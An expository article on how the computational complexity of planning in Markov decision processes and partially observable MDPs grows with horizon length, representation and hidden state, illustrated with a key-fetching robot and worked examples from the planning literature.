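# How hard planning becomes as the horizon lengthens and the state is hidden

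## What is a planning problem, and how is its difficulty measured?

Planning means choosing actions now for their results many steps later. A warehouse robot plans when it fetches a key before going to a locked door, and a factory manager plans when she replaces a machine that still runs. Operations research, control theory and artificial intelligence mostly describe such problems with one mathematical model, the Markov decision process, which goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. Computer scientists later began to ask how much computation the best possible program would need to solve one, how that amount grows when the results lie further off, and how much harder the problem becomes when the planner cannot see the whole situation. Their theorems also bear on whether an agent with limited computing power has to store estimates of the value of intermediate steps because it cannot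 work everything out afresh.

### Markov decision processes

The invented example used throughout is a robot that must fetch a key and open a door in a building. Thirty yes/no features describe the situation completely. Five encode in binary which of 32 rooms the robot is in, one records whether it holds the key, one records whether the door is open, and the other 23 cover details such as where the key is and which passages are blocked. At each step the robot can take one of two actions, driving to the next room on its round or using its gripper. The gripper picks up the key if the key is in the room, and turns it in the lock if the robot has brought it to the door. Holding the key is a *subgoal*, an intermediate condition that a plan aims for because it helps to reach the final goal.

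Each setting of the thirty features is one *state*, so there are 2^30 states, about 1.07 billion. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a), which gives the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. In an MDP, as *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes it, the agent may be very uncertain about what an action will do, but it always knows the current state before it acts. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. This is the Markov property, and it is less restrictive than it sounds because a modeller can include relevant history in the state, as the feature "holds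 the key" does.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. It can do better than a list of actions fixed in advance. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, gives the example of building a sand castle. Each attempt to dig a moat works half the time, and building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without one. The fixed list "dig, dig, build" succeeds with probability 0.4375. A plan that checks for a moat after each dig, and builds once there is one or after three digs, succeeds with probability 0.46875 and takes fewer actions on average.

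The *horizon* is the number of steps over which results count, and it can change what the agent should do first. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks describe an office robot that earns 3 points for each step on which nobody is waiting for coffee and 1 point for each step on which no mail is waiting. The robot always succeeds in handing over mail, but succeeds in handing over coffee only 30% of the time. With two steps left, it should pick up the mail. With three left, it should get coffee, because it has time to try the handover twice, which raises the expected total for coffee to 2.43 points, compared with 2.0 for mail. A policy for a finite horizon may therefore have to depend on the number of steps left as well as on the state.

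When a task has no natural end point, modellers usually let the process run forever and multiply a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. The quantity 1 − γ can be read as the chance that the process stops at any given step, for example because a robot breaks down. If no single reward exceeds 1 in size, the discounted rewards after step H add up to at most γ^H/(1 − γ). This bound falls below 0.01 after 66 steps when γ = 0.9, and after 917 steps when γ = 0.99. The number of steps after which discounted rewards are too small to matter at a chosen accuracy is called the *discount horizon*.

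The *value function* gives the expected total reward from each state, under a given policy or under the best one. Bellman's observation was that the best n-step value follows from the best (n − 1)-step values:

$$V_n(s)=\max_{a\in A}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'\in S}T(s,a,s')\,V_{n-1}(s')\Big],\qquad V_0(s)=0.$$

In this equation, each action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to, and the value of the current state is that of the best action. For an endless discounted problem, the same *Bellman equation* holds with a single function V* on both sides, and some optimal policy depends only on the state. *Value iteration* applies the equation repeatedly, once for each step of the horizon.

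Suppose the robot's lock sticks, so that turning the key opens the door with probability 0.8, and opening the door earns 1 point, once. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. When the robot is at the door holding the key, its one-step value is 0.8. Its two-step value is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.944, because the robot can try again if the first try fails. If the robot is instead one room before the door, beside the key but not yet holding it, its value is zero with one or two steps left, because it needs three steps to pick up the key, drive to the door and turn the lock. With three steps left, the value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, and with no time limit it is about 0.79.

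Once the robot has the whole table of values, it needs little computation to act well, because it only has to compare its two actions by looking one step ahead. Each entry in the table is a *stored value*, an estimate of worth that an agent computed or learned earlier and reuses without recomputing. The alternative is *lookahead*, a search at the moment of decision through the possible futures from the current state. With two actions and a horizon of H steps, plain lookahead has to consider 2^H action sequences. That is more than a billion at 30 steps, even before counting the different outcomes that chance can produce for each sequence.

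### Hidden states and beliefs

In a *partially observable MDP*, or POMDP, the agent no longer sees the state. After taking action a and reaching state s′, it receives an observation o with probability O(s′, a, o). The observation may be uninformative or wrong. For example, the office robot of Boutilier and colleagues has a mail sensor that, in the mailroom, reports mail with probability 0.92 when there is some and 0.05 when there is none. Anywhere else, it always reports no mail.

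A policy must now work from the history of actions and observations, which gets longer at every step. Fortunately the agent can compress it. The *belief* b is the probability distribution over states given everything observed so far, and when the agent takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief b′:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s\in S}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

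The sum gives the probability of reaching s′ after the action, given the old belief. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example in which an agent moves along a corridor of four squares, with the goal at square 3. The agent can recognise the goal when it is there, but the other three squares look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west. If the agent hits the wall at either end, it stays where it is. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three other squares, so its belief, the probability it assigns to each square, is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). After it moves east, but before it looks, the probabilities are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. It doesn't see the goal, which rules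 out square 3. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.667, gives a new belief of (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). If the agent moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, the probability that it is in square 4 rises to 0.736.

Why keep the whole distribution, when the most likely state would be so much shorter? Because a robot that is lost should sometimes read a sign or look for a landmark, and it can only judge whether that is worth the delay if it keeps track of how unsure it is. The full belief, on the other hand, loses nothing. No further detail of the past would help the agent to choose better. As Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, sets out, a POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, and it has a Bellman equation of its own:

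$$V_n(b)=\max_{a\in A}\Big[\sum_{s}b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid a,b)\,V_{n-1}(b_{a,o})\Big],$$

where b with the subscript a,o stands for the updated belief. The trouble is that there are infinitely many beliefs. Krishnamurthy's smallest example is a machine that is either new or worn, which the owner can judge only by the quality of its products. Its belief is a single number, the probability that the machine is still good, and that number can already lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the robot with the key, one belief is a list of 1.07 billion probabilities. Hidden state can raise the cost of planning steeply, and for some hidden-state problems without a time limit no algorithm exists at all.

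### Two ways to write down a building

A program's running time is judged relative to the length of its input, and the same building can be described by a very long input or a very short one. An *explicit representation* describes the problem with tables that have an entry for every state. Littman and colleagues, who call this "flat", use one matrix per action, with a row and a column for each state. The robot's problem would need two matrices of 2^60 entries each, or about 2.3 × 10^18 numbers in total. A table that listed only the states each action can lead to would be smaller, but it would still need a row for each of the 1.07 billion states.

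A *compact representation* describes the problem by its features and by rules for how they change. Littman and colleagues describe one such format, which has a small decision tree for each pair of feature and action, so the robot needs 60 trees. The tree for how using the gripper affects "door open" contains seven tests: whether the door is already open, whether each of the five room features matches the door's room, and whether the robot holds the key. The space saved depends on how regular the actions' effects are. If the gripper behaved differently in each of the billion states, without any pattern, the tree would be as long as the table.

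A third way to supply a problem is a *simulator*, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a randomly drawn next state and the reward. Anyone who has the compact rules also has a simulator, because drawing the new features one at a time from the trees is quick, though averaging over all possible next states can take much longer.

Value iteration shows how much the choice of representation affects the verdict. Each round of the algorithm updates one number per state, at a cost of at most |S|² × |A| operations, where |S| and |A| count the states and actions. Measured against the explicit tables this is modest, a polynomial in the length of the input. Measured against the thirty features it is exponential, since every added feature doubles the number of states. Nothing about the computation has changed. (Thirty features are in fact still manageable. A table of 1.07 billion values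 takes up between 8 and 9 gigabytes. Sixty features would need a billion times as much.)

A horizon that is short to write down can likewise require a lot of computation. In *unary*, a horizon of one million is written as a million marks, while in *binary* it takes 20 digits. Value iteration needs a million rounds either way, so the number of rounds is proportional to the length of the unary number but exponential in the length of the binary one, where each further digit doubles the rounds. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) bases its analysis on the binary case and notes that a discount factor written in binary can also imply a long horizon. The factor 0.999999 takes eight characters to write, but by the bound above, its discount horizon at an accuracy of 0.01 is over 18 million steps.

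### Worst cases, reductions and completeness

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes/no questions, so theorists recast planning as one. They may ask whether some policy opens the door with probability above 0.9 or, as Balaji and colleagues do, whether a given action is an optimal first step. An algorithm's *worst-case* time (or memory) is the most it uses on any input of a given length, and the theorems concern how this grows as inputs get longer. We can therefore learn little about one particular building from a worst-case result. Boutilier and colleagues say such results show how badly any algorithm can fare on an "arbitrarily unfortunate" instance, and they are more interested in the instances that typically arise in practice. That is fair, but a hardness theorem does rule out a method that is fast on every instance.

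Theorists show that a problem is hard with a *reduction*, a quick translation that turns every instance of a problem already thought to be hard into an instance of the new one with the same answer. A fast program for the new problem would then also solve the old one quickly. Littman and colleagues reduce satisfiability to planning. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of yes/no variables meets every condition in a logical formula. In the translated problem, the planner must commit to a list of actions that sets the variables one after another. One condition is chosen at random and hidden from the planner, and the plan reaches the goal only if its settings meet that condition. A plan that is certain to succeed exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. A fast method for finding such plans whenever they exist would therefore also solve satisfiability,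 for which nobody has found a fast general method.

A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it. A hard problem that is itself in the class is *complete* for it, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class. Five classes matter most for planning, and each contains the ones listed before it.

| Class | What it allows | A planning question in the class |
|---|---|---|
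| P | Time polynomial in the length of the input | Explicit tables, visible state, horizon in unary: is this first action optimal? |
| NP | Polynomial time to check a short proof of "yes" | Compact rules without chance: do 100 actions suffice to open the door? |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, with no limit on time | The same, with no limit on the number of actions |
| EXPTIME | Time exponential in a polynomial of the input length | Compact rules with chance, visible state, no step limit: does some policy open the door with probability above 0.9? |
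| NEXP | Exponential time to check a proof that may itself be exponentially long | Two robots with separate sensors and a step limit: can they jointly beat a given probability? |

In the NP row, the list of 100 actions is the short proof, because anyone can run through it and see whether the door opens. Without the limit, the shortest successful plan may pass through a large share of the billion states, and nobody can check a list that long quickly. A program can still explore such plans without storing them whole, which is why polynomial memory is enough. PSPACE sits inside EXPTIME because a computer with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many configurations, and it would loop forever if it repeated one.

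Only some of these classes are known to differ. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME and that NP is smaller than NEXP. An EXPTIME-complete planning problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm. Nearly all specialists believe that PSPACE-complete problems also need more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE or from NP, so it is too strong to say that PSPACE-completeness makes planning "provably intractable". Because P and EXPTIME differ, at least one class in the chain from P through NP and PSPACE to EXPTIME must be smaller than the next, but nobody knows which.

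P-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis note in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that they most likely have no highly parallel ones, in which case adding processors would not dramatically reduce the running time.

All these classes measure the work done after the input arrives, but an agent may have had years to prepare. The class P/poly covers that case. It contains the problems with *polynomial-size circuits*, where a circuit is a network of logic gates. A problem is in P/poly if, for each input length, a single circuit answers all inputs of that length correctly, and the circuits grow only polynomially with the length. Finding the circuits may take any amount of time. Informally, P/poly describes problems that a short table or small network can answer quickly, such as a network that reads the robot's thirty features and returns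 the right action. Every problem in P has polynomial-size circuits. Specialists doubt that PSPACE-complete problems do, but nobody has proved it, or even ruled out that every problem in NEXP has them.

### The same question in different classes

Littman and colleagues compare the known results for explicit and compact inputs. One problem is to decide whether some plan, of any size, reaches the goal with more than a given probability when the state is visible. This problem is P-complete with explicit tables. With compact rules it is EXPTIME-complete, or PSPACE-complete if the plan must finish within polynomially many steps. The classes differ because difficulty is measured relative to the length of the input, and compact rules can be exponentially shorter than tables describing the same world.

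The jump does not always occur. Littman and colleagues found that computing the average success of a plan that leaves the order of some steps open has the same complexity in both forms. Complexity also depends on the kind of plan. If the planner must find a fixed list of actions no longer than the problem description, the explicit version rises from P-complete to NP-complete, because the actions cannot depend on the state.

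Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues systematically studied these combinations for several types of policy and representation in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*. Their results range from classes of problems that highly parallel machines can solve easily to exponential space, which lies beyond every class in the table above. Statements such as "planning is PSPACE-complete" or "MDPs are easy" therefore have no definite meaning unless we know whether the states were listed in a table or described by features, whether the horizon was written in unary or binary, what the agent could observe, and which policies were allowed.

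## Does a longer horizon by itself make planning hard?

If the input lists every state in a table and gives the horizon in unary, a longer horizon adds work only in proportion to its length. The standard method is *backward induction*, which is value iteration with one round for each step before the deadline. The program begins at the last step and works back to the first. A round costs at most |S|² × |A| operations, as before, so a horizon of H steps takes about

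$$H\cdot|S|^2\cdot|A|$$

multiplications.

If we keep only the 32 rooms, the key and the door, and leave out the other 23 features, the robot's building has 128 states. Each round of backward induction then takes 128² × 2 = 32,768 multiplications. Thirty steps take just under a million, whereas plain lookahead would have to evaluate more than a billion action sequences. A thousand steps take 33 million, which an ordinary computer can still do in a fraction of a second. Backward induction needs so much less computation because many action sequences lead to the same few states, and the program computes each state's value only once per round.

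Removing the deadline doesn't make the problem hard either. For endless discounted problems, Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, describe a translation into a linear program, with one unknown for the value of each state and one inequality for each pair of state and action. Known algorithms solve linear programs in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the number of digits in the input. (In 1995 those algorithms were so slow in practice that people rarely used them for this, and value iteration and its relatives did most of the work.)

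### Why extra processors may not help much

Within a round of backward induction, a separate processor could update each state, but each round has to wait for the previous one. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis gave strong evidence that no method can skip most of the rounds in general, by proving that the planning problem is P-complete. Their proof starts from circuit evaluation, the problem of determining whether a network of AND and OR gates outputs true for a given setting of its inputs. Every problem in P reduces to circuit evaluation.

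The reduction turns each gate and each input into a state of an MDP. The process starts at the output gate and moves back towards the inputs. At an OR gate, the agent chooses which of the gate's two incoming wires to follow. At an AND gate, a fair coin flip determines the wire. The reward is 1 for reaching a true input and 0 for reaching a false one. (The original proof instead penalizes reaching false inputs, which is equivalent.) The horizon is the number of gates and inputs, so the process always has time to reach an input.

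If the output is true, the agent can always reach a true input, because at least one wire into a true OR gate carries "true" and both wires into a true AND gate do. If the output is false, some run of coin flips leads to a false input whatever the agent chooses. The best expected reward is therefore 1 when the output is true and less than 1 when it is false. For example, the circuit "(A or B) and C" outputs false when A is false, B is true and C is false. Half the time, the coin sends the process to the OR gate, where the agent follows the wire to B and earns 1 point. The other half of the time, the process ends at C and the agent earns nothing, so the best expected reward is 0.5. If C were true, it would be 1.

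A planner that ran very fast in parallel could therefore evaluate circuits very fast in parallel, and so could be used to solve every problem in P very fast in parallel. Here "very fast" means in time polynomial in the logarithm of the input length, using a polynomial number of processors. The problems that can be solved this way form the class NC. For a table with a million entries, that logarithm is about 20. Most specialists doubt that every problem in P is also in NC, but nobody has proved that any of them isn't. Even though planning is P-complete, graphics chips can still make it much faster in practice, because they can divide the work within each round.

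Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that the deterministic versions of these problems are in NC. For a finite horizon, this is because a plan is a path through the states when each action has only one possible result. To find the best path of 2m steps between two states, a program can try every possible midpoint and join the best m-step paths into and out of it. It can do this for all pairs of states at once, doubling the path length each round, so it gets from 1 step to 1,024 in ten rounds. With chance, the two halves can't be solved separately, because an agent can't tell which first half is best until it knows the value of every state in which that half might end, and those values depend on the second half.

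### A deadline with many digits

Backward induction needs one round per step, and a horizon of b binary digits can mean nearly 2^b steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis pointed this out in 1987, but they could not say whether a faster method existed. For the next three decades, theorists knew only that the problem was at least as hard as everything in P and no harder than EXPTIME. In 2018, Balaji and colleagues proved that, with explicit tables and the horizon in binary, deciding whether a given action is an optimal first step is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time. They also proved EXPTIME-hardness when the agent's only goal is to maximize its chance of reaching one target state before the deadline, as in the example of the robot and its door.

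This is surprising for a problem with so few states, because a program needs to keep only one value per state and can overwrite it in every round. If the values stayed short, a polynomial amount of memory would be enough, and the problem would be in PSPACE. But the number of digits in a value can be exponential in the length of the input. For example, if a value halves at every step, writing it exactly after a million steps takes about a million binary digits.

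Balaji and colleagues use this growth in their proof. They start with an arbitrary exponential-time computation and encode the contents of its memory as the digits of a few huge integers, which a simple program updates repeatedly. They then rewrite the program so that it only adds numbers and takes the larger of two numbers. These operations are close to what a round of value iteration does when it averages over next states and picks the best action. In the resulting MDP, the rounds of value iteration carry out the original computation, with the digits of the values serving as memory.

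Unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME, the theorem also rules out the pre-2018 hope that optimal policies always follow some regular pattern that is short to describe. If they did, a program could try the patterns one by one and evaluate each in polynomial memory.

A tiny problem can have an optimal policy that keeps changing however long the horizon is. *Solving H-Horizon, Stationary Markov Decision Problems in Time Proportional to Log(H)* (Tseng, 1990) gives an example with two states. In each state, the agent can either move to the other state for certain or let a fair coin decide where it goes. The only penalty comes at the deadline and depends on the agent's state. Suppose the penalty is larger in state 1. With one step left, an agent in state 1 should move, and an agent in state 2 should use the coin, because it can't stay put for certain. With two steps left, the best actions are reversed,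 because state 1 is the better state to be in with one step left. The best actions keep alternating with each extra step. But the discount factor is 0.5, and the difference in value between the two states shrinks by a factor of four with each extra step. If the final penalties differ by 1, the difference with 20 steps left is less than a trillionth.

An exact planner has to get such choices right, even though they would not matter to an agent with a real task. Tseng's algorithm takes advantage of this. It first runs backward induction from the deadline for enough rounds to guarantee that its chosen actions would be optimal if there were no deadline. It then fixes that policy and computes the result of following it for all the remaining steps by repeated squaring, which means multiplying the policy's table of transition probabilities by itself to get the two-step probabilities, then the four-step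 ones, and so on. For the 128-state building and a million steps, the second stage takes at most about 120 multiplications of 128 × 128 tables, or some 250 million elementary multiplications, compared with 33 billion for full backward induction.

For discounted problems, the algorithm finds the best expected total to within any chosen error ε. Its running time grows in proportion to log H, log(1/ε) and 1/(1 − γ), and polynomially with the size of the tables. The method is therefore polynomial if γ stays below some fixed number less than 1, but a γ of 0.999999 multiplies the running time by a million. An exact answer is guaranteed only if the endless version of the problem has a single optimal policy. The robot's problem does not meet this condition as it stands, because once the door is open nothing more can be earned and both actions are equally good. Without discounting, Tseng also requires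 that every fixed policy eventually reaches a final state where costs stop. The robot's problem does not meet that condition either, because one fixed policy is to drive round forever.

Tseng's result and the 2018 theorem are consistent, because a near-optimal planner may ignore differences that an exact one has to resolve. (An aside in Tseng's paper does conflict with the later theorem. He remarks that the exact problem can be seen to be in PSPACE, which would now imply that PSPACE equals EXPTIME.)

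The binary result matters little in practice for an agent that acts in real time. A horizon that takes 100 binary digits to write is around 10^30 steps, and an agent taking a billion steps a second would need tens of trillions of years to finish it. Such an agent could do a fixed amount of computation per step for any deadline it will actually reach. In the small building that amount is only 32,768 multiplications, but the size of the table is a more serious concern.

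### When the table is too large to write down

With the other 23 features restored, the robot has 1.07 billion states, and a round of backward induction over full matrices takes 2.3 × 10^18 multiplications, or about 73 years at a billion per second. A sensible program would skip the zeros in those matrices, since each action has only a few possible results. If each action has at most two, a round then takes about four seconds, and a thousand steps take a little over an hour. With sixty features, a single round takes almost 150 years even when the program skips the zeros. In each case the work is proportional to the horizon, so doubling the horizon doubles the work. For the program that skips zeros, adding one yes/no feature also doubles the work, and that feature can take only one line in a compact description.

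Exact calculation with compact rules can be hard even at a horizon of two steps. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 1997) gives a problem with only one action. The first use of the action sets all the features at random, and the second leads to the goal if those settings satisfy a given logical formula. The only possible plan is to act twice, but to find out whether it succeeds at least half the time, a program has to determine whether at least half of all possible settings satisfy the formula. This question is complete for the class PP, which lies between NP and PSPACE and covers questions about whether a majority of possible outcomes are favourable.

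A longer horizon makes planning harder because it lets choices and chance events alternate. Littman (1997), in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, proved that planning with compact rules is PSPACE-complete for polynomially many steps and EXPTIME-complete without a step limit, as mentioned earlier. He also proved that several popular notations for compact rules can be translated into one another with at most a polynomial increase in length, so these results don't depend on which of these notations is used.

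Polynomial memory is enough for the limited version because a program can search the tree of possible futures one branch at a time. For the thirty-feature robot and 100 steps, it stores the states on the current branch, about 3,000 bits, and a running total for each step. It discards a branch once it has added up the result. This takes very little memory but far too long to finish, since two actions with two possible results each at every step give 4^100 branches, more than 10^60.

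The problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE because it can encode a game in which the robot's choices and fair coin flips alternately set the features of a formula. The robot reaches the goal if the finished formula is true, so a plan that is certain to succeed must work for every sequence of coin flips. Deciding whether such a plan exists is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. If there is no limit on the number of steps, the same features can keep changing for exponentially many turns, and the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete. It is never harder than that, because a program can always write out the exponentially large table and solve the problem in time polynomial in the table's size.

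The result for unlimited steps is the only one that rules out a polynomial-time planner without an unproved assumption. This is why Mundhenk and colleagues call PSPACE-complete problems only "probably intractable".

Planning in a finite-horizon MDP given as explicit tables is P-complete if the horizon is in unary and EXPTIME-complete if it is in binary. With a compact description and a polynomial number of steps, it is PSPACE-complete. People often say that finite-horizon planning is PSPACE-complete without stating these conditions, which is wrong for explicit tables unless some of these classes turn out to be equal. The confusion is understandable, because the 1987 paper shows PSPACE-completeness for explicit tables when the agent cannot fully see the state.

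The unlimited-steps result also depends on how much weight the agent gives to distant rewards. Littman and colleagues note that a goal of this kind can be restated as a discounted reward, but that with compact rules the discount factor γ may have to be exponentially close to 1. If we instead fix γ at 0.99 and accept an error of 0.01, we can ignore rewards after step 917, and the branch-by-branch search needs only polynomial memory.

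### Long plans without any chance

With compact rules, planning can be hard even if the result of every action is known in advance. The usual formal model comes from STRIPS, an early planning system from the Stanford Research Institute. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. For the robot, turning the key has the preconditions "at the door" and "holds the key" and the postcondition "door open". Bylander proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions.

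A problem with only a few rules can require a very long plan. Imagine thirty switches in a row, all off. The agent can turn a switch on only when every switch to its left is on, and doing so turns all of those off. Thirty rules, one for each switch, describe the whole problem. The switches count in binary, so only one action is possible at each step, and getting all thirty on at once takes 2^30 − 1 actions, over a billion.

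Bylander's method lets a program look for a plan of that length without the memory to store it, by searching for the plan's midpoint. To find out whether state X can lead to state Y within N steps, the program goes through every possible state M and checks whether X can lead to M within N/2 steps, and M to Y within N/2 steps. It does each of these checks in the same way. The intervals shrink to a single step after about thirty halvings, and the program only has to store one midpoint per level, or about 900 bits in all. The search takes a great deal of time, though, because the program may try a billion midpoints at every level. An ordinary search that marked every state it had visited would finish after looking at a billion states, but it would need a mark for each of them.

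Planning gets easier when plans must be short. If actions can only make conditions true, no useful plan has more actions than there are conditions, and the problem is only NP-complete. If every action has only positive preconditions and a single postcondition, Bylander gives a polynomial-time method. This method covers a slightly modified form of the block-stacking puzzle, in which the planner can put all the blocks on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. However, other researchers have shown that finding the shortest plan for such a puzzle is NP-hard.

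Theorists still don't know where the hardness begins. Jonsson and colleagues showed in 2014 that planning is PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions and one postcondition, which refuted a conjecture of Bylander's. With at most one of each, the problem is NP-hard, but nobody has shown whether it is in NP. It is in NP if the shortest plan is never more than polynomially long, so Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) studied how long that plan can be in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*. They proved, using a program for solving logical formulas, that the longest a shortest plan can be is 29 actions for five features and 39 for six. For seven features they found a shortest plan of 50 actions but could not prove that 50 is the maximum. The plan for five features passes through 30 of the 32 possible states, while the one for six passes through 40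 of 64. That is some evidence against exponential growth, though from very small cases.

The table gives the complexity class of each version of the problem when the state is visible. For compact rules with chance, a horizon written in binary and no horizon limit share a row because both are EXPTIME-complete. The 2018 hardness result carries over to compact rules because explicit tables are easy to rewrite in that form. Exponentially many rounds over an exponentially large table still take only exponential time.

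| Representation | Do actions have chance results? | Horizon | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | No | Unary, or endless with discounting | NC |
| Explicit | Yes | Unary, or endless with discounting | P-complete |
| Explicit | Yes | Binary | EXPTIME-complete |
| Compact | No | Polynomially many steps | NP-complete |
| Compact | No | No limit | PSPACE-complete |
| Compact | Yes | Polynomially many steps | PSPACE-complete |
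| Compact | Yes | Binary, or no limit | EXPTIME-complete |

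## How much harder is planning when the state is partly hidden?

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that hiding part of the state raises finite-horizon planning from P-complete to PSPACE-complete when the model is given as explicit tables and the horizon is written in unary. This holds even when the horizon is shorter than the number of states, so planning can be hard without a long horizon or a compact description of the model. The difficulty comes from the number of different observation sequences an agent may have seen by the time it acts.

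### Plans that branch on observations

When the state is visible, a policy for 30 steps in the 128-state building is a table of 128 × 30 = 3,840 actions. When the state is hidden, the agent must choose based on its history. Kaelbling and colleagues draw such a policy as a *policy tree*. The root holds the first action, and a branch for each possible observation leads to the next action. With two possible observations, a tree for 30 steps contains 2^30 − 1 actions, about 1.07 billion.

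Krishnamurthy's example of a machine that is either good or worn is small enough to work through with invented numbers. Keeping the machine for a step earns 1 point if it is good and nothing if it is worn. If kept, a good machine wears out during the step with probability 0.2. Replacing the machine earns 0.4 points whatever its condition and guarantees a good machine at the next step. After each step the owner sees one product, which is high quality with probability 0.8 if the machine is now good and 0.2 if it is worn.

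Let p be the probability that the machine is good. With one step left, keeping it is worth p points and replacing it is worth 0.4, so the owner should replace it if p is below 0.4. The value of each action is a straight line when plotted against p, and the value function is the higher of the two lines at each p.

With two steps left there are eight policy trees, because the owner chooses a first action, an action to take after a high-quality product and an action to take after a poor one. Each tree again gives a straight line. Its worth in each state is a fixed number, and the belief only determines how much weight each number gets. Three of the eight trees are best for some value of p:

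| Plan | Value if good | Value if worn | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, then keep | 1.8 | 0 | above 0.91 |
| Keep, then replace only after a poor product | 1.768 | 0.32 | between 0.75 and 0.91 |
| Replace, then keep | 1.4 | 1.4 | below 0.75 |

At p = 0.8, the plan that depends on the product is worth 1.478 points. The best plan that ignores the product is to keep the machine twice, which is worth 1.44.

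The same structure appears in every finite-horizon POMDP with finitely many actions and observations. Krishnamurthy credits the result to Sondik. There is a finite set Γ_n of vectors, each with one number α(s) per state, such that

$$V_n(b)=\max_{\alpha\in\Gamma_n}\sum_{s}b(s)\,\alpha(s).$$

A finite list of vectors describes the value of every belief, even though there are infinitely many beliefs. Each vector defines one flat piece of the value function, and the difficulty is that there can be very many pieces.

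### How fast the pieces multiply

To build a plan for one more step, the planner chooses a first action and then, for each possible observation, any plan from the previous list. If |A| is the number of actions and |Z| the number of possible observations, the number of candidates is

$$|\Gamma_{n+1}|=|A|\cdot|\Gamma_n|^{|Z|}.$$

With two actions and two observations, there are 2 candidate plans at horizon 1, 8 at horizon 2, 128 at horizon 3 and 32,768 at horizon 4. Each count is twice the square of the previous one, so there are 2,147,483,648 at horizon 5 and about 9.2 × 10^18 at horizon 6. At horizon n, the count is 2 to the power 2^n − 1. This growth is called doubly exponential because the exponent itself grows exponentially with the horizon.

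The number of states sets the length of each vector but doesn't appear in the recursion, so a two-state machine has as many candidate plans as a 128-state building with the same numbers of actions and observations. In an MDP, where the state is visible, value iteration stores one number per state, however many rounds it runs.

### What pruning can and cannot save

Most candidate vectors are usually useless. A planner can discard a vector if, at every belief, some other vector is at least as good. It checks this with a linear program that searches for a belief at which the vector beats all the others. The planner can then safely build longer plans from only the survivors, because whatever the agent comes to believe, one of the surviving plans will be at least as good as any discarded one.

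For the machine, this leaves three of the eight two-step plans. The program then has to build 2 × 3² = 18 three-step plans instead of 128, and with these numbers, three of the 18 remain.

Even with pruning after every round, the list of candidates can be long if there are many possible observations. With ten observations and three useful vectors for each, there are 3^10 = 59,049 ways to choose one vector per observation and add them up. In *Incremental Pruning* (1997), Cassandra, Littman and Zhang analysed a method that avoids most of these sums. It combines the vectors for two observations, prunes the result, then adds the vectors for the remaining observations one observation at a time, pruning after each. They proved that the pruned list never shrinks from one step to the next, so it is never longer than the final list for that action. In this example, if the final list has five vectors,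 the method forms at most 129 sums. It was the fastest exact method they knew of at the time, and it solved problems that the main competing method could not solve within reasonable time limits.

However, pruning saves work only if the final list is short. As Krishnamurthy notes, in the worst case every vector is best for some belief and a program can prune none of them, so trying to prune only adds work.

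The program can also be slow when the list for each horizon is short, because it first makes a separate list for each action and then merges them, and a list for one action can be exponentially longer than the merged one. Kaelbling and colleagues report that this seems to be rare in practice, but they also explain why a method that always avoids it is unlikely to exist. If each round always took time polynomial in the size of the problem and of the merged lists before and after it, then NP would equal RP, the class of problems that randomized programs can solve quickly with a small chance of missing a "yes". Most specialists think the two classes differ.

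### Why polynomial memory is enough

The doubly exponential count applies when a planner must find the best plan for every possible belief. An agent that knows its starting belief has much less to compute. With two actions and two observations, one step can lead from that belief to at most four new ones, and two steps to at most sixteen. Over five steps, the agent chooses an action at no more than 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 beliefs, although there are more than two billion possible plans.

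A program can find the best action at each of these beliefs separately, because what the agent does after one history doesn't affect the reward it can get after another. But the number of beliefs still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Over 30 steps, there can be 4^29 beliefs, or about 2.9 × 10^17, at the last step alone.

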